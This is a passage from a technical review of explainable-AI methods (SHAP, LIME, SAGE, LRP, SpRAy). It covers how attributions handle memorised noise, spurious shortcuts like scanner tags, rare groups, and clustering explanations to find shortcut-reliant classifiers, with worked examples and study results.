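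Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, pointed out that SHAP values inherit this bias when they are calculated on data that includes the trees' training examples. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, measured the bias and proposed a correction. In one example, he left the passenger ID in the data when training a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. A random forest averages many trees trained on random samples of the data. For passenger 42, the ID got the second-largest SHAP score, while ticket class came fourth. Scrambling the IDs and retraining barely changed the spread of their scores, which is strong evidence that the scores reflected noise.

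The correction compares two forests:

1. Split the data into two halves and train a forest on each.
2. For every example in the second half, compute SHAP values from the forest that was trained on it and from the forest that was not.
3. For each feature, fit a line that predicts the second set of scores from the first, and multiply the first set by the slope.

Comparing the scores from two forests, each trained on a different half of the data, tests for overfitting one feature at a time. If both forests have learned a real pattern in a feature, they will give an example similar scores for that feature. If each has memorised its own half, the scores will be unrelated, and regressing one set on the other will give a slope close to zero. In a simulation with one informative feature and four noise features, the first set of scores explained 91% of the variation in the second for the informative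 feature, and 5% or less for each noise feature.

Loecher then simulated 2,000 examples with 50 features. The first feature had two possible values and the last had 51. Five of the first ten features affected the label. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026). The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scored higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one.

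| Scores | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP using only trees that had not seen the example | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Loecher's correction | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The correction was clearly the best in the first study and the worst in the second. Zhu and colleagues ran only five repetitions, against Loecher's 100, so chance may explain part of the difference. Tree depth may explain more. Loecher let his trees grow until a leaf could hold a single example, and *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found that SHAP's bias towards noise increases with depth. Zhu and colleagues required at least five examples per leaf in their experiments on real data. If they did the same here, ordinary SHAP had less bias to correct. The test also favours any method that lowers the scores of features with many values, because all the relevant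 features had few values.

Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no second forest. They imagine adding two examples of unknown class to a tree's leaves, calculate the range of values each SHAP value could then take, and keep the one closest to zero. This shrinks the SHAP values of noise features with many values, because these features tend to create small leaves, where two more examples make a large difference. The method scored 0.83 in the same test, barely above ordinary SHAP.

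A simpler precaution is to compute ordinary SHAP values only on held-out data. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) does so on the grounds that training data would inflate the scores of memorised features, and *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a similar reason. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) instead reports SHAP values for training examples and lists this as a caveat.

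Computing attributions on held-out data helps somewhat with a forest, because trees that memorised an example all push the output towards its label, while their effects partly cancel on a new example. But the second row of the table shows only a small improvement over the first in both studies, and there is none in the record-number example. An auditor learns more by comparing the two sets of scores, or by using the held-out labels, than by replacing the training-data bar chart with a held-out one.

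Loecher adds that these scores are biased only when read as a description of the world rather than of the model. The forest does split on the passenger ID, so an auditor who removes the ID's score from the chart hides the fact that the model uses it.

### Why held-out data can miss a shared shortcut

All these comparisons rely on patterns that hold in the training data but fail in the held-out data, such as a memorised record number. They don't help with the scanner tag in the pneumonia example, because its link with illness holds in both sets when the data is split at random.

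The table shows SAGE values for the pneumonia model, computed with squared error, independent replacement and the 1,000 training images as reference data. The balanced set has equal numbers of images in the four groups, so the tag no longer predicts illness.

| | Tag | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, either set | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Error removed, new images from the same scanners | 0.203 | 0.027 |
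| Error removed, balanced images | −0.150 | 0.046 |

On new images from the same scanners, the tag gets 88% of the credit for reducing the error, so it looks like the model's best feature. Only the balanced images show that it does harm, and ordinary SHAP does not change between the two sets. Loecher's correction would also leave the tag's score almost unchanged, since a forest trained on either half of the data would learn to use it.

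A result by Covert and colleagues explains why more data of the same kind would not help. They define SAGE with conditional replacement and consider a model that outputs the exact probability of each class given the features. With the logarithmic loss commonly used to train classifiers, a feature's SAGE value is an average of the information it adds about the label to each set of other features, so it is never negative. Any shortcut that adds information in the collected data therefore gets a positive SAGE value, just as a symptom of the disease would.

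The atrial fibrillation feature is an example of the same limit in a real hospital. Testing on held-out records from the first year would have confirmed that the feature was useful, and only later records showed that it was not.

### Do the scores match the true effects in the data?

Some researchers use attributions to learn about the world rather than the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data, such as which phone features customers prefer. Such a conclusion is justified only if the model has learned the true effects and the explanation represents them correctly.

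Ragodos and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 3 to 100 features. The conditions were close to ideal, with independent features, a linear rule and no noise in the labels. The models' test accuracy was between 82% and 99%. Yet with more than about 20 features, the sign of a SHAP score generally matched the sign of the feature's true effect less than half the time. LIME scores matched little more than half the time.

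The SHAP result is less alarming than it sounds, because in a linear model a feature's SHAP score changes sign when its value crosses the average. If values are above and below the average equally often, even perfect SHAP scores for a perfect model would match the sign of the effect only half the time. LIME's result is more worrying because the researchers had turned off its division of columns into quarters, so its weights should resemble slopes.

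In a separate simulation of loan applications, they looked for what determines how well the scores match:

- **What the score measures.** Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average raised the mean rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6.
- **How good the model is.** Both methods came closer to the true effects as the model's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.93 and 0.99. Even at 0.99 they made mistakes, because a model can predict well without combining the features in the way that produced the labels.
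- **Whether features depend on each other.** When being married made applicants more likely to have a cosigner, SHAP and LIME almost never gave marriage the right sign. But the researchers counted marriage's indirect effect through the cosigner as part of its true effect, and neither method is designed to measure that.
- **The settings.** LIME improved with a wider kernel and 10,000 altered copies instead of 1,000.

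Averaging 100 runs of LIME also helped, as did explaining a smaller network that predicted almost as well. None of these changes fully solved the problem, and Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the scores to form hypotheses, then test them by other means.

A more recent test found much better results under ideal conditions. In the blog post *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), both Bank of England staff, simulated 50,000 examples with 50 features and a linear target. They trained four types of model and compared the true ranking of the features with the rankings from SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and a fourth method, repeating the experiment 500 times. With independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. Much of the difference from the 2024 study probably comes from ranking features for a whole model instead of checking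 the scores for single predictions, and from having more data.

Even mild correlation between features, typically about 0.20 for a pair, lowered the median rank agreement to between 0.3 and 0.8 for most combinations of model and method, and in some runs the agreement was negative. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and reporting one score per group, though they concede that defining the groups can be a research project in itself.

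An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not match the true effects, and an auditor is looking for that mismatch. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model ranks the tag above the opacity, although the tag has no effect on illness. The same chart would mislead someone who read it as evidence about pneumonia. SHAP's *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* cautions that revealing the correlations a model has picked up does not make them causal.

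## Are explanations less reliable for rare groups?

A group's size can affect its explanations in three ways. Averaging scores over the whole dataset gives a small group little weight. SHAP's scores depend on which examples supply the replacement values, and most of those examples usually come from the largest groups. LIME or SHAP may also describe the model less accurately for some groups than for others. The first two effects follow from arithmetic, but the evidence for the third is mixed, and the smallest group does not always get the worst explanations.

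### A small group's weight in the global average

A SHAP bar chart weights every explained example equally. If group g makes up a share p_g of the examples, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value in that group is m_g, the feature's bar has length Σ p_g · m_g.

Suppose a second pneumonia classifier relies on opacity in adults but on the tag in children, perhaps because the children's ward has its own scanner. An auditor explains its predictions for 950 adults and 50 children.

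| Mean absolute SHAP value | Adults | Children | All 1,000 patients | Both groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0625 | 0.175 |
| Opacity | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.2875 | 0.175 |

In the chart for all patients, the opacity's bar is 4.6 times as long as the tag's, although in children the tag matters six times as much as the opacity. Leaving the children out would shrink the tag's bar only from 0.0625 to 0.05. With these numbers, the tag's bar would be longer than the opacity's only if children made up more than half of the patients.

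Weighting the groups equally doesn't solve the problem, because the chart would then make the model appear to use both features equally. Separate charts for adults and children would show both patterns, if the auditor knows which groups to separate and has enough examples of each. For example, if a feature's absolute scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 within a group, the group's mean has a standard error of 0.02 with 50 patients and 0.07 with five.

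### How the reference data change a SHAP score

With independent replacement, a SHAP score is the average of the scores SHAP would give using each reference example alone. If a reference example has the same value for a feature as the explained example, it contributes zero to that feature's score, because replacing the value leaves the input unchanged. A feature's score is therefore the share of references with a different value, multiplied by the feature's average score against those references.

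This is why the tag scores exactly zero in a tagged image when every reference image also has a tag. The table shows the scores for the original pneumonia model on an image with both a tag and an opacity. The model outputs 0.95 for this image.

| Reference images | Average output | Tag's score | Opacity's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 training images | 0.497 | 0.389 | 0.064 |
| Equal numbers from the four groups | 0.488 | 0.394 | 0.069 |
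| Ill patients only | 0.919 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Tagged images only | 0.933 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Untagged images only | 0.062 | 0.778 | 0.111 |

If all the reference images had a tag, an auditor would conclude that the model uses only the opacity. Reference images from ill patients would be almost as misleading, because 98% of such images in the training data have a tag. Taking equal numbers of reference images from the four groups changes little, because half of the training images already have a tag.

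Balancing the references matters much more when a feature is rare. Suppose that only 2% of images have a tag, and that it always raises the output by 0.80. If 2% of the references also have the tag, its mean absolute SHAP value over all images is only 0.031. If half of the references have it, its SHAP value is 0.40 or −0.40 in every image, so the mean absolute value is 0.40. Balanced references can keep a rare shortcut visible in a global chart, but the auditor has to know about the shortcut to balance it. Balancing the references by class requires only class labels, but it would change nothing here if half of the patients were already ill.

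Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tested class balancing on intensive-care records in which 8.8% of patients had died. They explained a neural network with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for such networks, using references with either 8.8% or 50% deaths. With the unbalanced references, they marked 14 points in the beeswarm plot that didn't fit the trend, such as an age score out of line with other patients'. With the balanced references, only three of these points remained.

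They then balanced the explained patients too, and two of the remaining three points disappeared. A patient's SHAP value does not depend on which other patients the user explains, so this second step can only have changed which patients the plot showed or how it coloured them. The last point belonged to a patient with one of the highest chloride levels in the data, whom the researchers considered a true outlier.

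Liu and colleagues also trained new networks on only the highest-ranked variables, and these networks predicted better when the variables were ranked after balancing. Neither result shows that the balanced scores describe the original network more accurately. A point that departs from the trend may reflect a real interaction, and the variables that help a new network most aren't necessarily the ones the original network used.

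References from a patient's own group can be useful for a different purpose, which is to compare the patient with others in that group. Suppose a model adds 0.005 to the predicted risk for every extra heartbeat per minute, and the average heart rate is 75 for adults and 115 for toddlers. For a toddler with a heart rate of 120, the heart-rate score is 0.225 with adult references and 0.025 with toddler references. With adult references, an auditor can see that the model wrongly treats a toddler's normal pulse like an adult's racing one. Toddler references hide that fault, but they correctly show that heart rate hardly distinguishes this toddler from others.

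### Does LIME imitate the model equally well for everyone?

LIME's weighted sum may match a classifier better for some people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared demographic groups by fidelity. Fidelity here is the share of people for whom the weighted sum and the classifier give the same yes-or-no answer. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of four datasets, withholding the sex or race data that defined the groups. The table shows how many percentage points LIME's fidelity in the worst-explained group fell below its average fidelity.

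| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two, by sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five, by race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two, by sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Two, by race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the bar-exam data, an auditor who checked only the average would overestimate LIME's fidelity for one racial group by 21 points. The gaps are smaller for logistic regression, probably because that model is itself a weighted sum passed through a smooth curve.

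The worst-explained group can be the larger one. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but fidelity for the worse-explained sex was only 6.9 points below the average. With two groups, the worse group's distance from the average equals the gap multiplied by the better group's share of the people. The better-explained sex therefore made up about a third of the people (6.9/20.6), so LIME did worse for men, who made up the other two thirds. Balagopalan and colleagues also fitted simple models to each classifier as a whole, and the largest group had the lowest fidelity in seven of the 16 combinations of dataset, classifier and simple model.

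Counting yes-or-no answers can also exaggerate a gap. An error of 0.05 counts if it moves an output across the 0.5 threshold, from 0.52 to 0.47, but not if it moves one from 0.90 to 0.85. For the neural network on the income data, LIME's average error differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, though positive and negative errors cancel in that average. The gap in AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 3.0 points, also much smaller than the gap in yes-or-no answers. That larger gap may have arisen because men had more predictions close to 0.5.

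The average error also matters because it can distort comparisons between groups. If an explanation's output is the classifier's output plus an error, the difference between two groups' average outputs changes by the difference between their average errors. Suppose a classifier's average output is 0.60 for men and 0.50 for women, and the explanation overestimates it by 0.01 for men and 0.06 for women. The explanation's averages are then 0.61 and 0.56, so the gap between men and women appears to be 0.05 instead of 0.10.

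SHAP had no fidelity gaps in this test, but only because its scores must add up to the classifier's output. The result doesn't show whether SHAP divides that output among the features equally well for every group. When the researchers limited the explanations to a subset of the features, SHAP had gaps too. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) add in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that equal attributions across groups would not make the explanations fair if some groups were less able to understand and act on them.

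It isn't clear how much these gaps affect decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who uses a bar-exam classifier and its explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to less equal decisions. But they assumed that a poor explanation reduces the officer's accuracy from 92.8% to 90% when the classifier is right, and raises it from 65% to 68% when the classifier is wrong. With those numbers, if the classifier is right 90% of the time, a 15-point drop in fidelity lowers the officer's accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

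### Differences that come from the model

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) looked at more aspects of quality. They applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to a logistic regression and a neural network on each of three datasets, which they split by sex or race. They measured fidelity in two ways, and also measured stability when the input changes slightly, consistency when the method runs again on the same input, and the number of features with more than a negligible score.

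Of 162 comparisons between groups, 18.5% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 30% for SHAP and 11% for LIME. But each test used five random splits of the same dataset, so a chance peculiarity of that dataset could recur in all five and look significant. The percentages also include differences in either direction, so they do not show that the smaller group usually got worse explanations.

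Dai and colleagues argue that a difference in fidelity or consistency between groups always means there is a problem with the explanation method, while a difference in stability or in the number of features may come from the model. For example, a model may use more features for one group. They are right about consistency, because only the method's random choices change from one run to the next. They found a significant difference in consistency in one of 36 comparisons, and that comparison used LIME.

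The paper is wrong about one of its fidelity measures, as its own results show. The measure adds a little noise to every feature except the five with the highest scores, then records how much the output changes. In a logistic regression, the gradient ranks the features in the same order for every person, so gradient explanations choose the same five for everyone. Yet on German credit data, this measure differed significantly between men and women for gradient explanations. The difference must come from the model and the data. A small change in the input moves a logistic regression's output almost three times as far when the output is near 0.5 as when it is near 0.9. A group with more borderline cases will therefore seem to have worse explanations.

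### Why explanations vary more when one class is rare

Credit data are usually imbalanced, because few borrowers default. *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* (Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan, 2024) used UK mortgage data from 2016 to 2020 to create increasingly imbalanced datasets. LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable as the imbalance increased, and two public credit datasets gave similar results.

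In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) followed the same approach with four public datasets. For each dataset, they drew 25 training sets of a fixed size at each of several default rates between 1% and 30%. They trained a model on each set and compared the explanations of the same 300 loans. The model, the reference data and LIME's or SHAP's random samples could all change between runs, so the design cannot show how much each contributed to the instability.

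Much of the variation in explanations probably comes from the model. At a default rate of 30%, every training set contains all the available defaulters, but at 1% it contains only a thirtieth of them, newly drawn each time. The smallest dataset has about 210 defaulters available for training, so a 1% training set has about seven. Models trained on different sets of seven defaulters are likely to differ, so faithful explanations of them should differ too.

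The type of model also matters. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) applied LIME to several tree ensembles trained on imbalanced business data and scored how stable the explanations were, with higher scores meaning more stable. On German credit data, the explanations scored 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

An auditor can separate the two sources of instability by explaining one fixed model several times with different random seeds, then retraining the model and explaining each new version with the same seed and reference data. If the explanations vary only after retraining, using more altered copies of the input will not stabilize them.

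### Weaker heatmaps for rare kinds of image

For images, Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025), in *Unpacking “Baby”*, asked whether a network's heatmaps are weaker for kinds of picture that were rare in training. Their method, XICH, uses Grad-CAM, not LIME or SHAP. It works in four steps:

1. Group the test images of one class, such as babies, into clusters according to the network's internal features.
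2. Combine four images from two of the clusters into a two-by-two mosaic and compute one heatmap for the whole mosaic.
3. Measure each cluster's share of the heatmap's total strength, and average it over 25 mosaics. A share above 0.5 means that the cluster dominates the other.
4. Assign the training images to the same clusters and count them.

In one example, babies seen from the front dominated babies seen from the side. Across the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, the least dominant clusters generally had the fewest training images, but the most dominant clusters did not consistently have the most. Aeroplanes were an exception. One aeroplane cluster contained only three images, but there was almost no dominance between the clusters, which Santos and colleagues attribute to their similarity.

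The strength of a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on how strongly the network's internal features respond, so the weaker heatmaps may accurately describe a network that responds less to rare kinds of picture. Dominance was not correlated with the network's confidence, so it may capture something that confidence scores do not. But the study did not test whether adding training images to the rare clusters would strengthen their heatmaps, and those clusters may also contain harder pictures, such as babies far from the camera.

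### What balancing the training data repairs

Balagopalan and colleagues also retrained their classifiers after duplicating people from the smaller demographic groups until all groups were the same size. This gives the small groups more weight in training but adds no new people to learn from. For the neural network, the gap between LIME's average fidelity and its fidelity in the worst group fell from 21.4 to 12.6 points on the bar-exam data, but only from 6.9 to 6.4 on the income data, and it rose slightly on the other two datasets. Even on the bar-exam data, the average difference in AUC between groups increased from 6.6 to 8.6 points.

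Balancing the classes can make the gaps larger. About 95% of the students in the bar-exam data passed, and a network trained on the original data predicted a pass for nearly everyone, so the researchers duplicated failing students until the classes were equal. The 21.4-point gap comes from a network trained this way. Balancing raised the average difference in LIME's fidelity between racial groups from 2.9 points to 12.2. A model that predicts the same outcome for nearly everyone is easy to approximate, so a small fidelity gap doesn't show that the model is good.

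Another option is to weight each training error by the money it would cost, so that a missed default on a large loan counts heavily. Ballegeer and colleagues found that credit models trained this way reduced costs but gave significantly less stable LIME and SHAP explanations than ordinary models, especially when defaults were rare. One likely reason is that a few large defaulted loans have more influence on what the model learns.

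If LIME itself causes a gap, changing how it fits its weighted sum may help. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted the sum once, found the altered copies for which the sum gave the wrong yes-or-no answer, and fitted it again with more weight on those copies. This method needs no information about demographic groups and leaves the classifier unchanged. With the neural network, it reduced the gaps in AUC on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one to two points remained in some cases.

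## Can clustering the explanations show that a model relies on a dominant group?

Auditors who can't read every explanation can cluster them and read a few from each cluster. If two examples have similar attributions, the model probably classified them by the same method, so each cluster should correspond to one of the model's methods. Unlike submodular pick, clustering also shows how many examples share each method.

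The 500 ill patients in the pneumonia data show why it helps to cluster the explanations instead of the data. If the tag and the opacity are columns in a table, a patient with both is equally far from a patient with only the tag and a patient with only the opacity, since each differs in one column. In SHAP values with independent replacement, the first distance is 0.14 and the second is 0.79. The ill patients therefore split by the tag, which is the feature the model mainly uses, into a cluster of 490 with a tag and a cluster of 10 without one.

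### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rather than LIME or SHAP. LRP passes a network's output back through its layers, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a share of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 0.6 and 0.2. At the end, every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the output.

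SpRAy then works on one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the scores in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Write the resulting graph as a matrix, the Laplacian L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal.
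5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of L, which are the numbers λ and vectors y for which Ly = λy.
6. Use the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as new coordinates for the heatmaps, and group them with an ordinary clustering program.
7. Have a person look at each cluster and judge whether the feature its heatmaps share is a valid one.

The Laplacian is useful because yᵀLy equals the sum of (yᵢ − yⱼ)² over all linked pairs. This sum is zero only if each pair of linked heatmaps has the same value in y. If the graph has several unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own value, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces.

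Suppose three heatmaps mark a tag and are all linked to one another, while two others mark the lungs and are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two clusters. If one tag heatmap is also linked to one lung heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one zero remains, but the jump from 0.52 to 2.31, called an eigengap, still suggests two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.52 separates them, with positive values for the tag heatmaps and negative values for the lung heatmaps.

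The third step limits how small a separate cluster can be. In a class of 500 images, k is about 6, so each heatmap must have six neighbours, and a group of fewer than seven images can't form a separate cluster.

### The horse tag and the aeroplane borders

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image regions. The two were almost equally good at ranking horse photographs above the rest, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

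The network's heatmaps marked horses and riders, while many of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps marked a copyright tag near the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they added it to a photograph of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the network.

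The researchers had already found the tag by reading heatmaps one at a time, so the horse case tested whether SpRAy could find a known shortcut. SpRAy found four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier. In one, the heatmaps marked the horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other parts of a showjumping scene. In the other two they marked the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. These two were probably separate because shrinking the heatmaps to a square changed the shape of the tag's area. The eigenvalues for the network's heatmaps indicated only one cluster, as did those for the photographs.

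SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. They had made photographs square for the neural network by repeating the edge pixels to fill the empty space. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produced plain blue bands. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps that marked the top and bottom borders. The researchers then tried five other ways of making the photographs square, and all five lowered the network's average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue bands lowered it much less than bands of random colours. This confirmed that the network used the borders, although Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the network did not depend mainly on them.

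Clustering the aeroplane photographs themselves instead separated planes in a clear sky from planes on the ground, which would not have led anyone to examine the borders.

### Clusters of SHAP values

For tabular data, researchers can cluster SHAP values directly. In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Lin and Fukuyama (2025) used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and can leave isolated points unclustered. They plotted the results with UMAP, which shows data with many columns in two dimensions.

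The method was tested on 1,500 simulated examples with ten features. The signs of two features largely determined the class. Examples where both were positive usually belonged to one class, those where both were negative to another, and those with one of each to a third, whichever feature was positive. The raw data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values of an XGBoost model formed four clusters, one for each combination of signs.

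With finer settings, HDBSCAN split one of the four clusters by a third feature that had only a small effect. Lin and Fukuyama present this as a sign of stability because the four main groups remained visible. But the number of clusters depends partly on the settings, so an auditor can't treat it as the number of routes in the model.

They then applied the method to 2,422 people whom doctors had classified as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. Two clusters of Alzheimer's patients had almost the same average prediction for different reasons. In one, a dementia rating based on interviews contributed 1.91 to the score for Alzheimer's disease and a short test of mental abilities contributed 0.22. In the other, they contributed 0.57 and 1.21. Cognitively normal people, by contrast, formed two groups in the raw data, depending on a gene variant, but a single cluster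 in their SHAP values.

Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the best treatment may differ between the two clusters of Alzheimer's patients. The clusters don't support that yet, because they show only which test results the model used, not what caused the disease or how patients respond to treatment. To avoid explaining memorised noise, Lin and Fukuyama explained each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts, repeated this with new divisions and averaged the scores. The averages describe many similar models, so the procedure doesn't quite suit an audit, which usually concerns a single model.

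#### Do different models give the same clusters?

In their 2026 comparison, Lin and Fukuyama repeated the analysis with a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network. On the simulated data, all three gave the same four main clusters. The decision tree's SHAP values also formed many tiny clusters, each corresponding to a leaf, because a tree divides the data into boxes. An auditor could mistake these tiny clusters for rare groups.

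On the Alzheimer's data, all three models were between 91% and 93% accurate, but their clusters differed. XGBoost's SHAP values formed several subgroups within each diagnosis. The neural network's values formed a separate cluster of cognitively normal people and a continuous band from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease. People from the same XGBoost subgroup were still close together in the network's plot, but there were no gaps between subgroups. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the network could use only the 737 people with no missing values, while the other two models used all 2,422. Some of XGBoost's subgroups might reflect which tests people had missed.

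On handwritten digits, the neural network was the most accurate model, at 98%, yet its SHAP values formed separate clusters only for the digits 5, 7, 8 and 9, while the other six overlapped. Lin and Fukuyama explain that the network recognises strokes wherever they appear, but SHAP assigns scores to individual pixels. The same stroke in two places produces two different sets of scores. Clustering pixel scores should therefore work better for a shortcut that stays in one place, such as a tag always in the same corner, than for one that moves around the image.

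These comparisons were visual, and none of the datasets contained a deliberately added shortcut. They show that SHAP clusters can recover the different ways a model reaches a prediction, but not how well the clusters reveal that one of those ways is unsound.

### A test with known groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on data whose groups they knew. Their attributions came from concept relevance propagation, a version of LRP that can follow the scores through chosen parts of a network, so the results apply to LIME and SHAP only by analogy. They used five image collections:

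| Collection | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Strength of a watermark |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Has the ovarian follicle begun to grow? | Size of the follicle |

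Each of the first four came in two versions with 1,000 images. The symmetric version had the same group shares as the pneumonia data. In the asymmetric version, one class was split 98 to 2 and the other was split evenly. Every rare group had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles was too small to resample, so the researchers kept its natural imbalance, in which the smallest group made up 7.8% of the images.

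They trained one network on each of the nine datasets. The test column for all groups gives the average of the four groups' accuracies.

| Dataset | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy, all groups | Test accuracy, worst group | Usable labels from SpRAy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 100% | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% | Yes |
| Squares, asymmetric | 100% | 92.0% | 68.1% | 12.0% | Yes |
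| Smiling, symmetric | 89.8% | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% | Yes |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 100% | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% | No |
| Blond, symmetric | 100% | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% | No |
| Blond, asymmetric | 100% | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% | No |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 100% | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% | No |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 100% | 88.5% | 75.4% | 42.1% | Yes |
| Follicles | 89.4% | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | Yes |

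The networks relied most on simple shortcuts such as background brightness. A person's sex is harder to recognise in a photograph, and the networks trained on Blond performed much better on their worst groups.

The last column follows the study's tables, which conflict with its text on Smiling. The text lists symmetric Smiling as one of the four failures, but the tables give results for the symmetric version and none for the asymmetric one. For symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy produced labels for only one of the two classes.

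"Usable" covers a wide range of quality. This table shows how well SpRAy found the groups of ten images, with the number of correct images worked out from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report:

| Rare group (ten images) | Images in SpRAy's version of the group | Correct images |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric: dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric: bright square, bright background | 11 | 9 |
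| Squares, asymmetric: bright square, dark background | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric: not smiling, strong watermark | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric: smiling, faint watermark | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric: cancer, hospital with few cancer images | 11 | 9 |

On Camelyon17, SpRAy found the rare cancer images but assigned only about two thirds of the healthy images to the right hospital. The healthy images were split evenly between the hospitals, so guessing would get half right.

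These results are also better than an auditor could expect. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They tried many settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce the results.

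The clustering results depended most on which network layer the scores came from. For background brightness, a middle layer worked better than a late one, while for the other datasets the best layer was usually one of the last two before the output. Judging the heatmaps by eye did not help choose the layer, because some clear heatmaps of faces clustered badly and some unclear heatmaps of squares clustered well.

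The test was difficult partly because the strength of the watermark varied continuously from 0 to 1, and the researchers divided the images at 0.5. Two images with strengths of 0.49 and 0.51 should have almost identical explanations but belong to different groups, so no clustering method could recover that boundary reliably. The copyright tag on the horse photographs was either present or absent, which makes it easier to detect by clustering.

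In some cases, SpRAy may have found a different shortcut. In symmetric Camelyon17, it separated a few images that had a black bar across them and all happened to be in the healthy class. In Blond, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as distractions from the shortcut they had chosen, but an auditor would have reason to investigate a black bar that appears only on healthy tissue. The researchers had no group labels for the bar or the background, so they could not measure whether the networks relied on them.

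#### Using the discovered groups to repair the model

Delzer and Bender then tried to repair the networks with five methods, four of which need group labels:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO continues training with extra weight on the groups that have the largest errors.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that represents the shortcut, and removes it.
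- RR-ClArC uses the same direction, but retrains the network to respond less to it.
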